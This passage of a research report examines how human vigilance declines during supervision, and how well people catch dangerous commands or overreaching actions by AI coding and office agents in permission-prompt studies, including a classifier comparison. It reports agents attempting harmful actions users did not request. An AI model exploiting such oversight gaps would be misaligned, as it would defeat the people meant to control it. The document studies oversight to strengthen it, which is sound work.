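Here *n* is the number of errors in each period and p̄ is the average of the two rates. Anthropic found catch rates of about 17 percent early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A tester needs about 105 errors in each period to tell those rates apart, which means 210 people if each person sees only one error. Detecting a fall from 80 to 60 percent takes about 81 errors per period, and detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent takes about 293, so halving the difference multiplies the number needed by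 between three and four.

These figures assume that every answer is independent, but one person's answers within the same hour tend to agree, because someone who has stopped looking will probably miss every error. If the correlation between answers is 0.2 and each person sees four errors in a period, the number of errors must be multiplied by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6. Comparing 17 percent with 5 percent then requires 168 errors per period, or 42 people.

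In the invoice test, the 240 errors in each hour would then provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. That is plenty to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 60 percent, but not enough to reliably detect a fall from 80 to 70 percent. The test will do somewhat better than this calculation suggests, because every clerk contributes to all three hours and so lasting differences between clerks cancel out of the comparison. A pilot can provide a rough value for the correlation, and the tester can simulate the whole experiment before recruiting anyone.

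The formula compares only two periods. A tester who plants one error per person would need more than 500 people to estimate the catch rate in each of five periods with similar precision. Recruiting enough people would be even harder if the supervisors had to be accountants or engineers who know the system, so planting several errors per person may be the only practical design for specialists.

### The lowest catch rate to expect

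A supervisor who has stopped looking can still catch errors by luck. If a clerk returns one payment in 20 without reading any of them, they will return about 5 percent of the wrong payments and 5 percent of the correct ones. The expected catch rate for someone who isn't looking is therefore their false alarm rate, not zero. Liu and colleagues note that someone who guesses on a four-option test can expect to get 25 percent right.

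The floor affects estimates of how many people have stopped. If L is the share of items that supervisors don't examine, p₁ is their catch rate when they do, and g is how often they object without looking, then

catch rate = (1 − L) × p₁ + L × g

and so

L = (p₁ − catch rate) / (p₁ − g).

If p₁ is 80 percent, g is 10 percent and the observed catch rate is 45 percent, supervisors are leaving half of the items unexamined. A tester who assumed that g was zero would estimate the unexamined share at 44 percent.

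The value of g should be the false alarm rate on items that people did not examine, which may differ from their overall rate. In the invoice test, the tester could estimate g as the fraction of correct payments that clerks returned, counting only payments they handled without opening any document.

Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, used the same idea in a fuller model. Every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, participants saw four numbers representing activity on a computer network and pressed a key if they judged the activity malicious. The model treats each response as either a judgement based on the numbers or a guess unrelated to them. Between the first four minutes and the last four, the estimated share of guesses rose from 5 to 7 percent, and the chance that a guess was "malicious" fell from 70 to 56 percent.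 The second estimate is rough because it rests on few guesses, but it suggests that the floor can be high and move during a session. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a study of 356 people who judged the distance between small marks, also found more guessing over time and fewer guesses that a signal was present.

The tester should measure the false alarm rate in every period and compare it with the catch rate in the same period. Supervisors who catch 5 percent of errors late in the session have stopped distinguishing errors from correct items if they also reject 5 percent of correct items, but not if they reject only 0.1 percent. When the two rates are close, the tester needs many errors to tell them apart. Even if the false alarm rate were known to be exactly 3 percent, reliably distinguishing it from a catch rate of 5 percent would take about 670 late errors.

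### Other reasons the curve may rise or fall

When people work at their own speed, fast reviewers reach more items, which can make the catch rate appear to fall even if nobody's performance has changed. Suppose that in a one-hour session, half of the engineers read carefully, answer 100 prompts and catch 90 percent of the errors, while the other half skim, answer 200 prompts and catch 40 percent. The catch rate is 65 percent for the first 100 prompts and 40 percent for the next 100, because only the skimmers got that far. The tester can avoid this by having everyone complete the same number of items, or by comparing only positions that everyone reached. With several errors per person, the person effects in the regression also help. With one error per person, the tester should assign its position in advance and report how many people never reached it.

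Dropouts can hide a decline in the catch rate. Buser and colleagues let screeners end a session whenever they felt tired or unable to concentrate, and the average session lasted about 35 minutes out of a possible 60. The results for minute 55 therefore come only from sessions in which the screener still felt able to continue, and may look better than they would if everyone had stayed. This doesn't undermine a policy of letting screeners stop when they are tired, but it makes the results weak evidence for requiring them to work for an hour.

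Gyles and colleagues kept their online session to 12 minutes so that fewer people would drop out. Researchers testing long shifts can't do that, but they can pay people for the full session, record when and why they leave, and calculate how much the dropouts could change the catch rate. Suppose 40 of 60 clerks stay to the last hour and catch 70 percent of errors. The rate for all 60 would also have been 70 percent if the other 20 had done as well, but about 48 percent if they had caught only 5 percent. A decline that appears under both assumptions is fairly secure.

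Learning can completely hide a decline. In the network task of Gyles and colleagues, people became more accurate at judging the numbers while their attention lapsed more often. These changes partly cancelled out, so the share of malicious activity they reported barely changed. Practice before the session reduces this problem but may not remove it. A stronger remedy is to give half of the participants a long break before the final hour. Both halves then have had the same amount of practice, but only one has worked without interruption, so a difference between them suggests an effect of continuous work.

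Learning also continues across days. The airport screeners detected more artificial threats as the months passed, which the researchers could see because their model included the day of the study. If everyone worked their longest sessions in the final weeks, this improvement could be mistaken for an ability to stay alert. The tester should therefore randomize the order of long and short sessions.

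A supervisor who discovers the first seeded error may start searching for more. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers two tasks with silent defects, one per round, and showed them their results between rounds. The share of defects that participants caught and fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Practice and learning that they had missed something could both have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Feedback can help sustain performance. In the 18-minute task reported in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell by 0.40 standard deviations with periodic feedback and 1.09 without it.

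Any alerting effect from a visible failure may fade quickly, which makes it harder to correct for. The programmers caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, but errors that closely follow other errors could make the catch rate misleadingly high.

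Adding a regression term for whether a person has already caught an error isn't enough to show whether catching it put them on guard, because people who have caught one are also likely to be better at catching errors in general. The tester can learn more by giving everyone an error at minute 100 and a randomly chosen half another at minute 20. If that half does better at minute 100, the early error probably put some of them on guard. Using only each person's first error avoids this effect but discards most of the data.

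Difficulty can also change with position in the session. In the programming experiment, the share of silent defects that people resolved ranged from 8 percent for one task to 75 percent for another, a far larger difference than most declines over time. For seeded errors, the tester can address this by rotating sets of errors through the session, and the regression's term for each error makes the estimate more precise. The surrounding work can become harder too, as when an agent begins a database migration with simple copying and leaves the complicated records until last. If the order of the work doesn't matter, the tester can vary it between participants. If it does, some participants can start fresh at the halfway point, after reading a summary of what the agent has done.

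The catch rate may fall more for some errors than for others as a session goes on. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes an analysis of a graduate admissions test in which the effect of moving a question from early to late ranged from a fall of 17 percentage points in the share of correct answers to a rise of three. For supervisors, the catch rate might fall most for errors that take several steps to check. The tester can let the effect of time vary between errors, but only if each error appears at several positions and enough people see it at each one.

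People may speed up when they know the end is near. Liu and colleagues cite a study of the same admissions test in which about half of the examinees had to guess on the last six questions of a section to finish in time. Others make a final effort, which psychologists call an end spurt. To prevent this, Gyles and colleagues told participants that the whole appointment would take less than 30 minutes but not exactly how long the monitoring would last. A tester can do the same by asking clerks to reserve three and a half hours and ending the session without notice after three. In jobs where everyone knows when the shift ends, the last minutes are part of the real work, so the tester should also plant errors there and report those results separately.

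## Why detection falls with time

If the clerks in the invoice test catch fewer wrong payments at noon than at nine, the developer's fix should depend on the reason. A break at half past ten should help clerks who are tired, but it would do little for clerks who have seen so many correct payments that they think the agent is rarely wrong.

Psychologists have proposed five main explanations, which predict different changes in the clerks' work.

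| Explanation | What the clerks should do later in the session | Where the decline should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Mental resources run down | Confuse wrong payments with correct ones more often | Fast, demanding work |
| An undemanding task lets the mind wander | Think about other things and overlook payments | Slow, monotonous work |
| People learn that errors are rare | Return fewer payments of both kinds | Work with fewer errors than the clerks expected |
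| Momentary lapses become more frequent | Miss some glaring errors as well as subtle ones | Work with many distractions, or with drowsy clerks |
| Trust in the machine grows | Check the agent less and spend the time on other tasks | Busy work alongside an agent that behaves consistently |

The explanations overlap. Boredom can cause lapses, for instance, and a clerk who trusts the agent may also be tired.

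### Exhaustion and boredom

Resource theory treats attention as a limited supply that demanding work drains faster than a person can replace it. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) defend this view in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. Part of their evidence is that blood flow to the brain slows over time during a task, and slows more when people must compare each item with a standard held in memory than when they can see everything they need. On this view, a clerk who has to remember each supplier's usual price should tire sooner than one who can see a price list beside the invoice.

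The theory's weak point is the resource itself, which still has no agreed definition after decades of research, as Chong and Baldwin (2021) point out in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*. It is unlikely to be fuel, because the brain uses almost the same total energy whether a person is working or resting. Chong and Baldwin still regard this kind of fatigue as real, and suggest that prolonged effort overloads the connections between nerve cells.

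The improvement after Mackworth's telephone call is also hard to explain if detection falls because people run out of some mental resource, since a request to do better doesn't replenish it. The call may have made people draw on reserves, but unless someone can measure those reserves, the theory can fit almost any result.

According to underload theory, people's attention drifts because the work gives them too little to do. Casner and Schooler interrupted pilots during simulated approaches to ask what they were thinking about. Gouraud and colleagues, who describe the experiment, report that the pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system. The pilots could have used the free time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated matters.

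*Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) also links wandering thoughts to the decline in performance over time. This link doesn't show that boredom came first, because tired people may let their minds wander too. In a third account, which combines the two theories, people's capacity stays the same, but they devote less and less of it to the task, sometimes by choice. This would explain why people who earned rewards for good performance did better and stayed engaged for longer in an experiment by Massar and others, described by Chong and Baldwin.

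### Learning that errors are rare

Expectancy theory explains the decline without fatigue or boredom. People estimate from experience how often errors occur, and then object about that often. If half of the payments in the practice session are wrong but only one in 20 is wrong in the real one, clerks will start by returning too many payments and gradually return fewer, so their catch rate will fall as they adjust to the lower error rate. Fraulini and colleagues cite Craig, who described this adjustment as a by-product of poor training. Testers can reduce it by using the same error rate in both sessions, or at least by telling participants that errors will be rarer in the real one.

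Rarity may also affect how thoroughly people look. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that people look directly at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare. A clerk who opens two documents instead of three will catch fewer errors and probably raise fewer false alarms, just like a clerk who reads everything but is less willing to object. Calculating d′ and c could therefore show a stricter criterion for both clerks, although only the first is checking less.

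### Splitting the decline into its parts

Catches and false alarms give only two numbers per period, too few to separate sensitivity, the criterion, lapses and guesses. To separate them, McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, varied the signal strength and plotted how often people responded at each level, which produces an S-shaped psychometric curve.

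Suppose the clerks also check bills for repairs, which have no list price, and must return any that seem too expensive. If *x* is the overcharge as a percentage of a fair price, the chance that a clerk returns the bill is

p(return) = (1 − L) × Φ[(x − k) / s] + L × g

As before, L is the share of bills that the clerk doesn't examine, and g is the share of those that the clerk returns anyway. k is the overcharge at which an attentive clerk returns half of the bills, and s is larger when the clerk's judgement of prices is more erratic. The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

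The table compares a fresh clerk (k = 50, s = 30, L = 0) with three clerks who have each changed in one way. The first has a k of 80, the second has an s of 60, and the third has an L of 0.3 with a g of 0.

| Share of bills returned | No overcharge | 20% | 50% | 80% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh clerk | 5% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| More reluctant to object | 0.4% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 100% |
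| Less able to judge prices | 20% | 31% | 50% | 69% | 99% |
| Not looking at 30% of bills | 3% | 11% | 35% | 59% | 70% |

When the overcharge is 80 percent, all three changes appear as a decline in detection. At 200 percent, only a clerk who has stopped looking at some bills misses many of the errors. A few errors this obvious are worth keeping in the test because a clerk who looks at the bill will rarely miss them, although a pilot would normally lead the tester to drop them as too easy.

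McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last blocks of a visual monitoring task performed by 99 young adults. They found that by the last block, people were more reluctant to respond, less able to tell signals from other items, and more prone to lapses.

Later studies support the first and third changes better than the second. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* reanalysed data from 553 people doing a different task, and found a stricter criterion and more lapses but no loss of sensitivity. It plausibly suggests that the results differ because McCarley and Yamani's participants had to remember a standard, and their memory of it may have faded. A replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses.

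*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports the toughest test of whether sensitivity falls over time. Psychologists have generally expected it to fall when items come quickly and are hard to judge, so participants made 40 judgements a minute against flickering visual noise. The results still gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The paper also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported such a loss, and traced that finding to a statistical model that did not fit the task.

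Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many losses of sensitivity reported in older studies were really changes in the criterion, misread because false alarms were rare. Fraulini and colleagues replied by citing a meta-analysis of 42 studies that found a substantial loss of sensitivity. They added that very low false alarm rates also distort estimates of the criterion, so nobody can use such data to prove that sensitivity stayed the same.

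The second point is fair. The meta-analysis is less persuasive because averaging the 42 studies would not remove the distortion if many of them had very few false alarms. Psychometric curves are better evidence because they draw on responses to signals of many strengths. They suggest that people sometimes lose sensitivity, especially when they have to remember a standard, but less often than psychologists used to think.

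Most of this evidence comes from tasks in which people judge what they see, such as the distance between two marks. Supervisors of AI agents more often check facts. A clerk who opens the delivery record and reads it will see that 30 chairs arrived, not 40, however tired they are. Gyles and colleagues argue that when a question has a definite answer, mistakes are more likely to be guesses or slips than errors of perception, so an apparent loss of sensitivity may not be real. If clerks miss more of these errors late in the morning, the most likely reason is that they didn't open the record or didn't read it properly.

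Experiments with numbers and other symbols have had very inconsistent results. Gyles and colleagues describe an experiment by Warm and others in which people watched pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when people had to report pairs whose digits differed by no more than one, but rose when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Another laboratory could not reproduce the rise. In Gyles and colleagues' own network-monitoring task, detection barely changed.

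### A consistent machine and competing work

None of these tasks involved a machine that people could come to trust. The flight simulation that gave the first evidence of complacency did, and it mainly compared automation that performed steadily with automation whose performance varied. In this simulation, described in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people, each for four half-hour sessions.

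*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults did tracking and fuel management by hand while automation monitored four meters. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. In the constant condition, the automation caught 14 of the 16 in every ten-minute period for half of the participants, and nine for the rest. In the variable condition, it alternated between catching 14 and nine from one period to the next. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved away from the centre.

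People in the two conditions did about equally well for the first ten minutes. After that, those with variable automation always did better. After 40 minutes, they were detecting more than 80 percent of the faults the automation missed, while detection in the constant condition stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and people in the constant condition improved but did not catch up.

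People whose automation missed seven of 16 faults did not do significantly better than people whose automation missed two. This only partly fits the usual description of complacency as trust that builds up with success, which predicts that people with the less reliable automation would watch it more closely. The researchers proposed that people form a view of a machine early on and stop revising it if nothing about the machine changes. The pattern over time also differs from a vigilance decrement, because the gap between people with constant and variable automation widened mainly as those with variable automation improved.

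The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, so exhaustion is an unlikely cause. The result suggests that people had moved their attention to the tasks that clearly needed it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

If a real agent makes errors at a steady rate, a test script in which the agent performs well for half an hour and badly for the next may keep supervisors more alert than they would be at work.

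### An hour of baggage screening

Airports are a good place to compare laboratory results with real work because the EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of viewing images at a time. Screeners must then spend at least ten minutes away from the images, according to CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, says the limit probably comes from traditional vigilance experiments rather than research on baggage, but this explanation is based on a conversation with an airport security expert.

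Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, had professional screeners check simulated cabin baggage for 60 minutes. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked without breaks. Detection performance did not fall in either group. The breaks made no difference to detection, but they made the work more pleasant. Sterchi (2023), in *Should Security Officers Be Limited to 20 Minutes of X-Ray Image Screening?*, reports that distress increased slightly more among those who worked without breaks.

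Buser and colleagues report that the screeners' behaviour changed during the hour, although their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones did not. When one bag in eight contained a target, false alarms fell between the first 20 minutes and the second, and screeners kept getting faster throughout the hour. Changing how common the targets were also shifted the screeners' criterion, which is how readily they judged a bag to be dangerous. Real screeners see targets far less often than one bag in eight, so the result is weaker evidence about work in which errors are very rare.

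An hour may also be too short to reveal some changes. Buser and colleagues describe a four-hour laboratory study by Ghylin and others in which professional screeners caught fewer targets, raised fewer false alarms and responded faster after the first hour. This suggests that they had become less ready to flag an item, or were searching less, without becoming worse at recognizing a threat.

The four-month airport study, in which the hit rate fell only when screeners were working fast, gives the laboratory result some support. As a session went on, the 22 screeners who could work for up to an hour rejected fewer bags and spent less time on each. They reported no more distress than 19 colleagues who kept to the usual 20 minutes. Buser and colleagues think these changes fit a theory by Rubinstein, in which people speed up to save effort before they are exhausted. They suggest that regulators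 consider a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. However, the screeners received immediate feedback on artificial threats, which may have helped keep them alert.

Performance can even improve with time. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that experts who read screening mammograms mostly did better as they went on. It suggests several differences from watching a radar screen that may explain this: a mammogram stays visible until the reader decides, the images are more varied, and readers are personally motivated to find cancers. These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the result, and comparing radar with mammography can't show which of them are right.

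### Cars and unmanned vehicles

Supervising a moving vehicle is closer to Mackworth's task, because the supervisor has only a limited time to respond to a hazard. McWilliams and Ward list 20 papers on attention during partially automated driving. Most of the experiments used simulators, with drives lasting two to 60 minutes. In one, 168 people drove for either 10 or 30 minutes, some by hand and some with automation, before facing a single emergency. In this literature, drivers commonly respond more slowly the longer they have been driving, and more slowly with automation than without it.

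These studies mostly show slower responses rather than missed hazards, but the difference matters less on a motorway than at a desk, because a car at 108 kilometres an hour travels another 15 metres during a half-second delay. The studies also give an incomplete picture of how the decline develops, because nine of the 20 papers relied on a single critical event per driver. McWilliams and Ward left out studies in which drivers had, or could choose, another task, so their list is better evidence about underload than about the complacency that competing work produces.

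The longest sessions come from simulations of unmanned vehicles. In *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Cummings and colleagues had people supervise vehicles for four hours, during which they needed to give input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. MIT News describes the work as watching four aircraft and choosing areas for them to search. As expected, participants paid less attention as the hours passed, and they were distracted for almost half of the time. But they generally reacted faster to events the system generated as the session went on. According to MIT News, some people performed well although they were distracted for nearly a third of the session.

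*Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, an MIT thesis on the same kind of work, also found that attention fell from hour to hour. Low workload did not necessarily worsen performance. The best performers paid more attention than the others, and coped with boredom by concentrating extremely hard or by switching between activities to stay engaged.

Distraction can be harmful even when an operator answers the system's prompts quickly, because they may still overlook an error that the system doesn't announce. If the engineer supervising the database migration responded quickly to each prompt, that would be little evidence that they had noticed the name of the folder.

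### Why no single time limit follows

Detection is most likely to decline when signs of an error disappear quickly, the machine sets a fast pace, the supervisor has to remember what a correct item looks like, and errors are rare. Supervisors are also more likely to neglect a machine that always behaves the same way when they have other urgent work. The evidence for these effects is fairly good because experimenters have varied each condition, although much of it comes from simple tasks. It is less certain that varied work and personal motivation help, because the evidence comes largely from comparisons between different jobs.

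How soon detection falls depends on the combination of factors. Gyles and colleagues cite a laboratory task in which detection began to fall within five minutes, whereas the baggage screeners kept up their performance for an hour. Buser also found marked differences between screeners in how well they performed and how long they wanted to work, so a time limit that suits the average screener will be too long for some and shorter than necessary for others.

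A time limit also addresses only some of the causes. A break may help someone who is tired or bored, but a clerk who believes the agent is reliable will probably still believe it afterward. Less competing work or occasional feedback on planted errors might help that clerk more.

Permission prompts wait for an answer, which should help engineers catch harmful commands. But harmful commands are rare, the agent behaves much the same from hour to hour, and the engineer usually has something else to do, all of which should make detection harder. A developer can't use Mackworth's half-hour or the screeners' hour to predict when engineers will stop reading, and so has to test sessions of different lengths, with and without breaks. If a break doesn't restore the catch rate, the developer should look at the engineer's other work and the number of harmless prompts before shortening shifts.

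## Tests of people supervising AI coding agents

In August 2026, Anthropic published the most direct test of whether people keep reading permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so their own projects were not at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

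The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 16 percent. They caught about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those after 50 or more other prompts.

### The testers and the classifier

Anthropic compared the testers with a classifier, an automated check that reviews each command and blocks those it judges dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and its rate did not change with the length of the session. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers denied only six that it allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

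| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. They denied 5.2 percent of those, compared with 14.6 percent of the commands it blocked, a gap that chance would rarely produce. This suggests that a company can't count on people like these testers to catch much of what the classifier lets through.

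Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers rejected in the study, so their false alarm rates cannot be compared. Without those rates, nobody can tell whether the testers' performance declined because they grew more reluctant to object or because they failed to notice the danger.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a low figure for human review. It published the results while announcing that auto mode, which uses the classifier in place of most prompts, would become the default setting for many customers. In the same announcement, it credited auto mode with about 25 percent more completed code changes among business customers who adopted it. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and a difference of 800 to six is too large to result from small choices in the analysis. But Anthropic also chose the commands, testers and working environment,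 all of which could affect the 13.6 percent. Commenting on the post a day later, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that constant approvals make people careless. He was more cautious about the company's claims that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, and asked for independent confirmation.

Anthropic also offered some evidence from ordinary use. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged in each group.

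### How much of the failure came late

Testers' catch rate fell by about 70 percent, from 17 to 5 percent, but it was very low even at the start. If every tester had stayed as careful as the early ones, 83 percent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. Shorter sessions could have raised the late catch rate by about 12 percentage points, but catching the remaining commands would have needed a different remedy.

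The fewer testers saw the command late, the less certain the decline is, and Anthropic did not report that number. The published rates imply that the late group was at most about 28 percent of the total, or 300 people with 15 catches, because the average catch rate was 13.6 percent, the late rate was 5 percent, and no group did better than 17 percent. If the late group had only 100 people and five catches, the confidence interval for the late rate would run from about 2 to 11 percent, and the decline would still be fairly clear. With 40 people and two catches, the interval would run from under 1 to 17 percent, and the decline could be due to chance.

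It is also unclear what the decline means. Anthropic did not report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, so the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who skimmed from the start. It reported session length in prompts but not in minutes. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the data cannot show whether individuals lost attention gradually or stopped reading all at once. And if testers denied about 3 percent of all prompts, as users of the product do in ordinary work, the 5 percent catch rate late in sessions is hardly better than denying prompts at random.

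Many people missed the command early on, and some of them may not have known that it was dangerous. Anthropic's post describes the participants as professional testers, while the caption on its chart calls them developers, and a professional tester does not necessarily know what every command does. Anthropic did not report showing testers the command afterwards and asking what was wrong with it. Doing so would have separated people who lacked the knowledge from people who had not read the prompt.

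Others may have read it and decided it did not matter. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer permission requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. A tester in a disposable environment, with no files of their own to lose, had less reason to object than an engineer working on a company's customer records. But the testers knew they were in an evaluation, which should have made them more careful, so it is hard to say whether 13.6 percent is too low or too high for ordinary use.

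Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval and 3 percent of its permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be right, but a plan also gives them far more to disagree with, including matters of taste, and nobody knows how many of the plans were bad.

### Tests in which harmful requests are common

Other researchers have measured some of what Anthropic left out, but harmful requests were much more common in their tests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and had each of them approve or deny 12 actions by an office agent. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set at the start. For example, a user might tell the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then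 fills a report with the raw invoice data and, several steps later, makes a harmless-sounding request to send the report to the auditor.

Each volunteer used one of four screens. The first was an ordinary prompt that briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attached file contained raw invoice rows.

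With the ordinary prompt, people caught 45 percent of the forbidden actions and wrongly rejected 8 percent of the legitimate ones. With the fourth screen, they caught 76 percent and wrongly rejected 14 percent. In the pooled answers, sensitivity (d′) rises from about 1.26 to 1.77, and the criterion (c) falls from 0.75 to 0.19. The volunteers therefore became better at telling forbidden actions from legitimate ones and also more willing to object.

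Most of the improvement came from adding information, since people with the plain log already caught 68 percent. The further gain from linking the steps was uncertain and may have been zero. The experiment suggests that oversight can fail even when supervisors aren't fatigued, because someone who reads every word of a prompt can still approve the wrong action if the prompt doesn't contain the evidence.

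The extra evidence on the fourth screen took longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the ordinary prompt, and the volunteers rated the work considerably more demanding. The extra time and effort are tolerable for 12 decisions in a 20-minute session, but the engineer supervising the database migration, who receives a prompt about every 30 seconds, would have no time left for anything else. Hossain and colleagues did not test sessions long enough to show whether people would still read the fuller screen after 50 prompts.

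Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately let through 40 percent of the overreaching actions.

Another group first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could tell the agent to go ahead, to ask first, or never to act. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. People still let through 60 percent of the actions that exceeded the request, even though fewer prompts should have left them more attention for each one. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead,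 they had approved 133 when asked.

Fewer prompts did not lead to better answers in Yan's study. But the groups differed in more than the number of prompts. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, or that anything the agent asked about was a reasonable request. Eighteen prompts are also too few to wear most people out. Yan's result is a reason not to assume that reducing the number of prompts is enough, but it does not show that cutting 200 prompts to 20 would be useless.

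### A game with 409,000 decisions

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes the largest collection of approval decisions, which comes from a browser game. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are threats. They made 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 plays, about ten per play. About 34 percent of the commands were harmful, and the average player missed a third of those.

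Miss rates varied widely with the type of command. Players missed 12 percent of the obviously destructive commands, 24 percent of those that made lasting changes to the computer's settings, 33 percent of those that sent data elsewhere or ran outside code, and 35 percent of those that reached for information beyond the task. They did worst on harmful commands with familiar, routine names, approving 53 percent of them even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed what the command would do.

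The game also recorded false alarms. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Seven percent approved everything. Players blocked one routine clean-up command 45 percent of the time, presumably because deleting anything looked suspicious.

These results suggest why 83 percent of Anthropic's early testers approved a clearly dangerous command. People playing the game expected threats and caught 88 percent of obviously destructive commands, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason for the testers' mistake. Most of them probably weren't looking for danger. The comparison is loose because the commands differed and the game attracted readers of a technology forum, who may have known more about such commands than the testers did.

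The game is weak evidence about how time affects oversight, because each play lasts only about a minute. Players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end, which scalex.dev presents as a possible sign of fatigue. But players may also rush when they see the clock running out, as the article acknowledges, and this would produce the same curve without fatigue. The article also groups plays by how many commands the player finished. Because a mistake freezes the game for a few seconds, a player's errors affect which group the play ends up in.

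Put side by side, the tests of approval give very different catch rates:

| Test | Who approved | How common harmful requests were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approval of each action | People without a software background | 39% | 60% |
| scalex.dev | Players of a browser game | About 34% | About 66% |

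The catch rate is far lower in the only test where harmful requests were rare, which is consistent with the prevalence effect. But prevalence cannot explain the order of the other three rates, and the tests also differ in the people, the work and the visibility of the evidence. None of the figures in the table can therefore be quoted as the general rate at which humans catch an agent's mistakes. For a developer whose agent seldom does anything dangerous, Anthropic's figure is probably the most relevant of the four, even though it lacks data on false alarms.

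### Where a review of code breaks down

Programmers who supervise agents review code and approve commands, and they may do one more carefully than the other. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. An action such as reading a secret file may leave no trace in the finished code, so a good code review does not make up for a careless approval. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than others did. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and grow more relaxed, but a survey taken at a single time cannot show whether that is the reason.

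Code reviewers can also become more permissive. According to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), as 400 repeat reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for changes proposed by agents rose by 14.5 percentage points overall. It is unknown how many faults they missed.

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with 36 programmers gives the most detailed account so far of how a review fails. Each programmer did six short Python tasks in two rounds of three, and the researchers planted one silent defect and one visible failure in each round. The instructions warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, programmers could read and edit it, test it with their own inputs and question the agent.

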